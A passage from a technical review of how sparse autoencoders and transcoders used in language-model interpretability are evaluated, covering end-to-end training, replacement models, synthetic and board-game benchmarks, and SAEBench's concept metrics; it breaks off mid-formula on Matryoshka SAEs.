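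Adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction in turn reduced the damage to predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error does affect predictions. If it stays constant at untested widths, making SAEs wider will eventually stop reducing either the squared error or the harm to predictions. This is an extrapolation, however, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

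### Training an SAE on the model's output

Researchers can also train an SAE to preserve predictions directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

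Here $y$ is the original next-token distribution, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution after substitution, and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Training updates only the SAE and leaves the language model's weights fixed. An SAE trained this way is called an end-to-end SAE.

An end-to-end SAE may preserve the model's output by a different internal route. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request because later layers read a direction for harmful intent. The SAE could drop that direction and instead write to another that happens to make refusal words likely. The predictions would be the same, but anyone reading the latents would get the wrong account of why the model refuses.

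Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small. Inserting the end-to-end SAE moved later-layer activations much further from the originals than inserting a standard SAE did. Two training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many sets of latents can produce the same output.

They responded by also penalising squared error in the layers after the SAE. If the SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE, the loss becomes

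$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. Nothing in this loss asks for an accurate reconstruction at layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can still leave out whatever the later layers don't use. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that did similar harm to its predictions:

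| Trained to match | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE. Training to match later activations kept most of this advantage, brought the error in later layers close to that of the standard SAE, and made the latents consistent across random seeds. Automated interpretability scores were no worse. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAE twice as much data did not noticeably improve it.

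This addresses much of the worry about a different route. But the new term is a squared error, so it can still give too little weight to faint directions in later layers. Braun and colleagues also acknowledge that it may encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

They also considered whether training on a metric makes it a worse metric, and argued that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. That seems right as a requirement, but once an SAE has been optimised for low substitution loss, a low loss is weaker evidence that its latents are the ones the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim tested whether GPT-2 uses the latents by pushing its activations along their individual directions. They expected latents from end-to-end SAEs to affect the output more than latents from standard SAEs, but found that they did not, and latents from SAEs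 trained on the output alone had the weakest effect. They compared SAEs with a similar L0, which they admit may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs because these explain more of the model's performance with the same number of latents.

Methods that need little extra compute can also achieve much of the gain in substitution loss. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs mostly on squared error and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This reduced the rise in cross-entropy loss by 20% to 50%. Small trained adapters gave similar improvements, and combining the methods gave less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they all correct the same simple error. On SAEBench's tests with labelled concepts, some scores improved and others fell. So a large improvement in substitution loss doesn't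 necessarily make the latents better at isolating concepts.

### Rare behaviour in an average

An invented example shows how little the average loss would change if an SAE broke the model's refusals completely. Suppose that the tokens where a refusal begins make up 1 in 100,000, and that the loss on them rises from 0.1 to 8.1, so the probability of the correct token falls from about 90% to 0.03%. The average loss rises by only

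$$\frac{8}{100{,}000} = 0.00008$$

In the earlier invented example, this would raise the substituted loss from 2.2 to 2.20008 and lower the loss recovered from 98% to 97.9992%. Another SAE that preserved refusals perfectly but added 0.0001 to the average loss elsewhere would rank lower.

A larger sample would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't give rare tokens more weight. Lee and Heimersheim's main experiments used about 2 million tokens, which at this frequency would include about 20 relevant ones. Rare tokens also contribute very little to average KL divergence, or to the training signal in end-to-end training on ordinary text. Text length matters too, and Gao and colleagues thought their 64-token passages might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

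An evaluator could instead report the loss separately for prompts where the behaviour occurs. That would expose the failure, but the evaluator would first have to decide which behaviours matter and collect examples of them. The test would then require labels, which would remove much of its appeal.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Substitution becomes harder when researchers replace many parts of a model at once, because errors in one layer change the inputs to the next. They do this to trace how a model reaches an answer, usually with transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse set of latents, so it can replace the MLP's computation.

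In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The researchers replaced all the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions, let attention run normally, and called the result a replacement model.

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Yet the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original model was correct but less than 80% confident. Even so, the replacement model often predicted a different token despite a fairly low error at each layer.

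Researchers can study a particular prompt with a local replacement model, which fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer. The replacement model reproduces the original activations and output exactly, but this doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because the correction would produce the same match with an untrained transcoder.

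Ameisen and colleagues therefore score how much of the explanation depends on these corrections. They graph the influences between input tokens, latents, corrections and the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through latents. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from latents or tokens instead of corrections. For one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61 and single-layer transcoders 0.37, but their completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

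Neither score shows that the original model works the way the graph describes. A cross-layer latent can skip steps that the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents at the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but if the chain is real, it misrepresents how the model works. An end-to-end SAE has a similar problem when it takes a different route to the same output.

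Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change to the activations in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but they matched the magnitude of the effects less well and seemed to match their direction slightly less well too. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in magnitude comes from fixing the normalisation factors, so the transcoders may not be the cause.

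*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because the test used a small set of prompts from the tasks under study. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to image generation. It replaces all 32 MLPs in the FLUX.1 schnell model without corrections and compares the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts.

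Reconstruction error and KL divergence can rank replacement models differently, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They built replacement models from the original MLP neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token and setting the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and KL divergence, as Ameisen and colleagues had found with their own version of the neuron baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This reduced the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the fraction of variance unexplained was still substantially higher than the transcoders'. Further corrections improved the reconstruction without improving the KL divergence.

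The pattern held across several models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, so some of its advantage may come from the training target, as it does for end-to-end SAEs.

The neurons had lower KL divergence but were worse at isolating specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski used sparse probing to find a neuron and a transcoder latent for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. The latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.

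## Tests where the true features are known

Shabalin and Piotrowski could compare neurons with latents on two-word phrases because they had chosen the phrases in advance. Several groups have taken this idea further by building or picking a setting where they already know the features, training an SAE without using that knowledge, and comparing its latents with the known features. Researchers who use artificial activations choose the features themselves, while those who use a trained network know only facts about its input, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard, and must show separately that the network represents those facts.

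### Artificial activations

The artificial models described earlier had five and 50 features. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and generates each activation in four steps:

1. Choose which features fire. Their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the pattern found in word counts, where a few items are common and most are rare. They range from 40% of activations down to 0.05%, and some features tend to fire together.
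2. Draw a strength for each feature that fires.
3. Apply the hierarchy, which covers 10,880 of the features. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire, so "dog" requires "animal" and rules out "bird".
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

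Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features so that no two latents share a feature and the total similarity is as high as possible. If $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $t_i$ is the true direction of feature $i$, and all directions have length one, then for $M$ latents and $N$ features

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}} |d_j \cdot t_i|$$

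The F1 score measures how well each latent's firing matches that of the feature closest to it in direction, and the benchmark averages the score over all latents. Two latents can be matched to the same feature, so an SAE with many copies of one good latent could have a high F1 score without a high MCC.

The benchmark compared five trained designs, two of which have not been described above. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, using only its first few latents, then progressively larger groups, up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but did poorly on both recovery scores. Matryoshka had the best recovery scores but did poorly on explained variance.

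Matching Pursuit seems to reconstruct well by using accidental overlaps between directions. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less variance. Making features more correlated had a similar, milder effect across designs, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1.

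Even the best Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two recovery scores, MCC and F1, can also disagree. When feature strengths varied more, for every design MCC rose because the feature directions stood out more clearly, and F1 fell because weak firings were harder to tell from interference.

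*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler data set, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no hierarchy or correlations among them. On average, 20 features fired at once. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data.

In a paper that appeared in February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on data with 3,200 known features. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK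 recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Korznikov and colleagues have since revised their abstract, which now gives the 7% to 9% figure for those three designs.

SAEs with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in how many features they had found. They mostly found the frequent features, which the distribution of firings may explain. By a rough calculation, the most frequent 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all firings and the rarer half for less than 1%, so an SAE could miss the rarer half and lose almost no explained variance.

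### Whether artificial data makes the test too easy

In both data sets, every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume. This isn't always true of real models, so one might object that the data sets are built to suit SAEs.

This objection gives no reason to discount failures. If a design can't recover features when its central assumption is true, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the assumption is only partly true. *SynthSAEBench* makes this argument, which answers people who explain every failure on a real model by saying that the features there aren't linear. But the paper also concludes that the bottleneck is SAE designs and training rather than the assumption about features, and that doesn't follow. The experiments show that SAEs can fail even when the features are linear, but nonlinear features may also contribute to failures on real models.

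The reply also depends on the artificial data being favourable in other respects, which is harder to establish. In *SynthSAEBench*, each feature's nearest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, which the paper estimates is as crowded as a billion features would be in Gemma 2 2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is roughly 0.36. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since real features are correlated, but real features may also be less crowded than theirs. Still, TopK recovered the features nearly perfectly when they were equally frequent, so the problem was solvable, and crowding alone can't explain why the other three designs did worse.

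Success on artificial data is weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to real models, because on Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with parts fixed at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. But the metrics in that comparison may not be able to detect the advantage, so it's unclear whether TopK finds more true features in that model.

*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns from language models, including the strong concept scores of Matryoshka SAEs despite poor reconstruction. This is some reason to take it seriously, and Chanin later used it to audit the concept metrics themselves. But nobody knows how many features the synthetic data should have, or how correlated they should be, and real networks may have properties that nobody thought to include.

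### Chess and Othello

A test on a trained network doesn't build in the assumption of linear features, because the network learns its own representations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this model and a similar one trained on 16 million human chess games. Linear probes can read the state of the board from both models' activations.

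The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. They also listed board properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128 (two colours on 64 squares).

Coverage measures whether each property has a latent of its own. For every property $g$ in the list $G$, it takes the best F1 score that any latent $i$ achieves as a detector, where the latent counts as on if it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest value:

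$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

Board reconstruction measures whether the position can be recovered from the latents together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its latents is on, and compute the F1 score of the predicted board.

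Suppose that five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never elsewhere. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33, and so is the coverage of this property. Board reconstruction would still find every knight. The best scores were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
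|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs had captured most of the board, but individual latents often didn't correspond to a single square. Whether that is a failure depends on what one wants. A latent for a common arrangement of several pieces may describe a chess position well, but it adds little to the coverage score because the researchers chose squares as the units. They also tested strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, but these too came from their own knowledge of the game.

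The new metrics, coverage and board reconstruction, partly matched the old ones. Both were highest around the bend in the trade-off curve, where SAEs reconstruct well with few active latents. But SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by L0 and loss recovered, while the larger ones scored higher on both new metrics.

Board games are also an awkward test of sparsity because many squares are occupied at once late in a game. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that latents in an Othello model were active far more densely than in language models. In the late MLP layers, the average number of active latents was close to 128, the number of dimensions. An SAE that performs poorly on board games might therefore do better on text.

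### A dictionary made from labels

The closest substitute for a list of a language model's true features is a dictionary that researchers build from labels and test on the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built and tested one in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used a task for which earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 small finds the answer. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

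They described each prompt by three attributes, namely the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. The direction for a value $v$, such as "the next name is Mary", is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average. An activation is then approximated by the overall average plus three directions:

$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid v] - \mathbb{E}[x], \qquad \hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{next}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

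Changing Mary to another name means subtracting Mary's direction and adding the other name's. Such edits led to the same prediction as inserting the activation from a prompt that had actually been changed more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the three attributes are close to what the model uses, although another set might work as well.

Makelov and colleagues then compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways. In the first test, approximation, they replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked whether the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They also did the reverse, removing the reconstruction and leaving only the average and the error, to check whether that difference disappeared. SAEs trained on prompts from the task did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still.

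In the control test, an algorithm removes or adds up to $k$ latents for each prompt to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the altered prompt. Nobody has to interpret the latents, so an SAE can do well even if they mean nothing to a person. With two to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the next name. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, sometimes discarding almost the whole reconstruction, and did no better than task-trained SAEs with random directions.

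The third test looks for latents whose firing matches an attribute, or a simple combination of attributes, and checks whether they affect the model's answer. The SAEs did better on this test. Many latents had clear interpretations, and in the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the well-matched latents often preserved much of the model's performance. Interpreting the latents therefore gave a more favourable impression of the SAEs than using them to edit the model.

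One failure bears directly on reconstruction error. At one attention head, both names mattered about equally to the model's answer, but the directions for the next name were slightly longer than those for the repeated name. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs learned latents for many of the next names and few of the repeated ones. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the longer directions, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names, so the small difference in length had determined which feature the SAEs mostly learned.

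Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively and used only the original design with the L1 penalty, so later SAEs might come closer to the supervised dictionary. The method is also hard to extend because it needs a task that researchers already understand well enough to label.

### Images that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label without responding to the thing labelled. If most birds with spotted breasts in a data set stand on branches, a latent for branches will look like a latent for spots. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test for this with pairs of images that differ in exactly one labelled attribute. They made the pairs by editing photographs with an image generator, then checked the results with a classifier and by hand. The edits in one set, synCUB, change a bird's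 features, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one. Those in the other, synCOCO, remove an object such as an umbrella from an everyday scene.

They first match latents to attributes on the original photographs, allowing up to three latents per attribute because an SAE may have split a concept. The matching score is the F1 score of the group, which counts as on if any member fires. A bigger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE. They then run the SAE on each edited pair and compute

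$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in firing for the latents matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the change for those matched to the removed one. If the "spotted" latents switch on and the "solid" ones switch off, the pair contributes 2. If nothing changes, it contributes 0. In synCOCO, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

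Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. On the bird images with CLIP, the matching score of TopK SAEs rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs' latents agreed better with the labels but responded worse when the attribute itself changed. On everyday scenes, the TAPAScore of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also declined at larger sizes, while their matching score held steady or improved.

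The decline had exceptions. JumpReLU SAEs stayed roughly stable on the birds when the researchers matched groups of latents, and Matryoshka SAEs kept improving on the scenes up to 2,048 latents. The largest dictionaries here are much smaller than those used for large language models, so the best size here probably won't transfer. The scores also depend on the human labels, since researchers pick the wrong latents for a poorly labelled attribute before the paired test begins.

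Still, the result makes the chess finding about larger SAEs less certain. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with the board but never tested which latents responded when a single piece changed. Their coverage score also uses the best latent in the whole dictionary, without correcting for dictionary size as Klotz and colleagues do. Chance can't explain most of the score, because SAEs did so badly on the model with random weights, but it could explain some of the difference between 4,096 and 8,192 latents. A better test would use pairs of games that lead to boards differing by a single piece.

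## Metrics for single concepts and what SAEBench found

Unlike chess, with its pieces and squares, ordinary text has no fixed list of things to check latents against. Researchers testing SAEs on language models therefore choose a few concepts that people can label, such as a person's profession or a city's country, and measure how well the latents isolate them. SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, includes four metrics of this kind: sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It also includes automated interpretation, where the concept isn't chosen in advance but named afterwards by a language model. Its other three scores are loss recovered, an adapted absorption rate and a test of unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

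### Watching when latents fire

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept and looks for latents that track it. Suppose the task is to recognise nurses from short biographies. Let $\bar{f}_i^{+}$ be the average value of latent $i$ on biographies of nurses and $\bar{f}_i^{-}$ its average on the others. SAEBench ranks the latents by the difference

$$s_i = \bar{f}_i^{+} - \bar{f}_i^{-}$$

and trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the top $k$. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 new texts. SAEBench repeats this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. It uses $k$ = 1, 2 and 5, and Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$.

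A high score with one latent is meant to show that the concept has a latent of its own. If the SAE has split nurses into several narrower latents, or if more specific latents have absorbed some of the cases, accuracy with one latent should fall, though it may recover when the classifier can read five. For comparison, a classifier that reads one raw coordinate of the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B averages about 0.65 accuracy. All the SAEs in the suite did significantly better than raw coordinates. Chanin points out that the classifier chooses its own cut-off, so a latent that also fires weakly on unrelated texts can still score well.

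Automated interpretation starts from the latent instead. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes and collects text on which each one is active, with the relevant tokens marked. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes a description. The judge, again GPT-4o mini, then sees the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order, and predicts which of them activate the latent:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{14}$$

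Of the 14 passages, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. A high score means that the description predicts where the latent activates. But most latents don't activate on most random passages, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 10 times in 14, or 71%. A score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

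Automated interpretation doesn't require anyone to choose concepts in advance, so it can cover latents that no labelled data set would reach. For the same reason, it can't detect missing concepts. An SAE with no latent for harmful requests could score very well if its other latents were easy to describe. Sparse probing and automated interpretation both use only the values of the latents and ignore the decoder, so they can't show whether a latent's direction affects the model as its label suggests.

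### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) changes an SAE's latents to test whether they separate an entity's attributes. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built its data set from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A model that reads "Paris" represents its country, continent and language together. If an SAE has separated them, a researcher should be able to change the country without changing the language.

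The researcher runs the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies the values of the latents chosen for "country" from Tokyo to Paris. The SAE decodes the altered code, and the model continues from the result. If it now says that Paris is in Japan, the edit has worked, and if it still says that people in Paris speak French, the edit hasn't spilled over. For a target attribute $A$, and the set $\mathcal{B}$ of the other attributes,

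$$\text{Cause} = \Pr(\text{answer about } A \text{ becomes Tokyo's})$$

$$\text{Iso} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \Pr(\text{answer about } B \text{ stays Paris's})$$

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where the probabilities are proportions over many pairs of entities and many prompts.

An edit that did nothing would have a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of 1, provided the model answered correctly to begin with, so its disentanglement score would be about 0.5. In the original experiments, on Llama 2 7B, an SAE scored 0.486 on new entities and 0.468 on new wordings of the prompts, which is no better than leaving the model alone. The best method that Huang and colleagues tried scored 0.601 and 0.656. It learned a set of directions from examples of which answers should change and which should not.

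Reconstruction error may partly explain why the SAE did poorly. Huang and colleagues warn that an SAE with any reconstruction error can't return the activation to the model intact, while the methods that use rotations can. Some attributes may also be inseparable in the model itself. In Llama 2 7B, even the supervised methods struggled to separate a city's country from its language, which is the example people use to explain the metric, although they could separate language from continent. A perfect score on that example may therefore be impossible.

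SAEBench applies the test to cities and Nobel laureates in Gemma 2 2B. It selects latents by training a mask, effectively a switch for each latent, on 7,000 examples to raise the cause and isolation scores together. In Chanin's measurements, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents reached 0.68 on cause, 0.74 on isolation and 0.71 on disentanglement. Karvonen and colleagues report that a directly supervised method can reach 0.87. Because a trained mask selected the latents, these scores don't show that a person would have found the right ones by reading their descriptions.

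### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Changing a few influential latents may change an answer even if the concept is spread over many others. Karvonen and colleagues therefore wanted a stricter test, in which the evaluator sets latents to zero. Zeroing latents removes a concept completely only if the evaluator has found all the latents that carry it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) does this with a deliberately biased classifier. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) derived it from SHIFT, in which a person decides which latents to remove. The evaluator trains a linear probe to tell professors from nurses but shows it only male professors and female nurses, so the probe can use profession, gender or both. The evaluator then tests the probe on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

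The two cues agree on half of the balanced set. On the other half, which consists of female professors and male nurses, any prediction that is right about profession is wrong about gender. The probe's accuracies on the two labels can therefore average at most 75%. If removing the gender latents works, accuracy on profession should rise above its level when the probe used both cues, and accuracy on gender should fall towards chance.

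To choose the latents, the evaluator trains another probe to detect gender. If $w$ is that probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, the latent's attribution is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\text{women}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{men}})$$

The first factor measures how strongly the latent's direction moves the gender probe, and the second how differently the latent fires on biographies of women and men. A latent that fires equally on both gets zero. The evaluator sets the $n$ latents with the largest absolute attributions to zero, decodes the rest and runs the biased probe on the result. The score is

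$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on profession before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias.

Suppose the biased probe is right about profession 65% of the time. After the evaluator zeroes 20 gender latents, it is right 80% of the time, and the unbiased probe is right 95% of the time. Then

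$$\text{SCR} = \frac{0.80 - 0.65}{0.95 - 0.65} = \frac{0.15}{0.30} = 0.5$$

so the ablation has closed half of the gap. If it had damaged the profession signal as well, accuracy might have fallen below 65%, and the score would have been negative.

SAEBench normally adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after an ablation of this kind, so that only the chosen latents change. SCR therefore doesn't directly penalise inaccurate reconstruction. But any gender information in the error remains after the ablation, so an SAE that failed to capture gender in its latents would score badly.

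In the best 2024 result for professors and nurses on the small model Pythia-70M, accuracy on profession rose from 0.72 to 0.91, while accuracy on gender fell from 0.77 to 0.52, which is almost chance. On Gemma 2 2B, the biased probes relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues removed the profession latents instead, and accuracy on gender rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The concept that the SAE has to isolate therefore depends on what the probe learned, even though the procedure is the same.

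### Damaging one probe and sparing the others

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which the same 2024 paper introduced, works with any data set of texts sorted into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions and five Amazon product categories. The evaluator trains a probe for each class, finds the latents that contribute most to one probe, zeroes them and measures how much worse every probe performs.

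Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the evaluator has zeroed the latents chosen for class $i$. Then

$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the drop in the intended probe's accuracy, and the second is the average drop for the other probes. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70, and lowers the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average, dentists contribute $0.25 - 0.02 = 0.23$. The appendix to SAEBench reverses the subtractions, which would give a successful ablation a negative score. The version here follows Chanin's description and matches the positive scores that researchers report.

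A high TPP score requires the chosen latents to contain most of what identifies a class and little of what identifies the others. The score also depends heavily on how many latents are zeroed. On the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured a TPP of 0.045 with 20 latents zeroed and 0.345 with 500. SAEBench tests between 5 and 500 latents for both SCR and TPP. Its main setting is 20 because a person could realistically inspect that many, and by that standard a concept spread over 500 latents is not usefully isolated.

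### What SAEBench compared

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for the benchmark, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They aimed for L0 values from 20 to 640, though some SAEs ended up near 1,000. The seven designs were ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so training data can't explain the differences in their scores.

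SAEBench also evaluated principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites data along its main directions of variation, by treating its output as an SAE's code. PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but nearly every component is active on every token. On sparse probing, the SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as the number of latents or components available to the probe rose from one to five. Gemma Scope latents were also easier for a language model to describe than PCA components, MLP neurons or raw coordinates of the residual stream.

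Among the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss. TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-annealing followed in that order, and ReLU came last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappeared, although ReLU and P-annealing remained behind.

The SAEs ranked differently on concept metrics. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. P-annealing SAEs also beat Gated SAEs on absorption, despite recovering less loss. Someone choosing a design by the usual trade-off curve would not have picked Matryoshka SAEs, even though they did best at isolating labelled concepts.

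### How nested dictionaries change the latents

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is the design that must reconstruct each activation from progressively larger portions of its dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 65,536 latents. In the largest, the portions contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all of them. If $\mathcal{M}$ is this list of sizes, the training loss is

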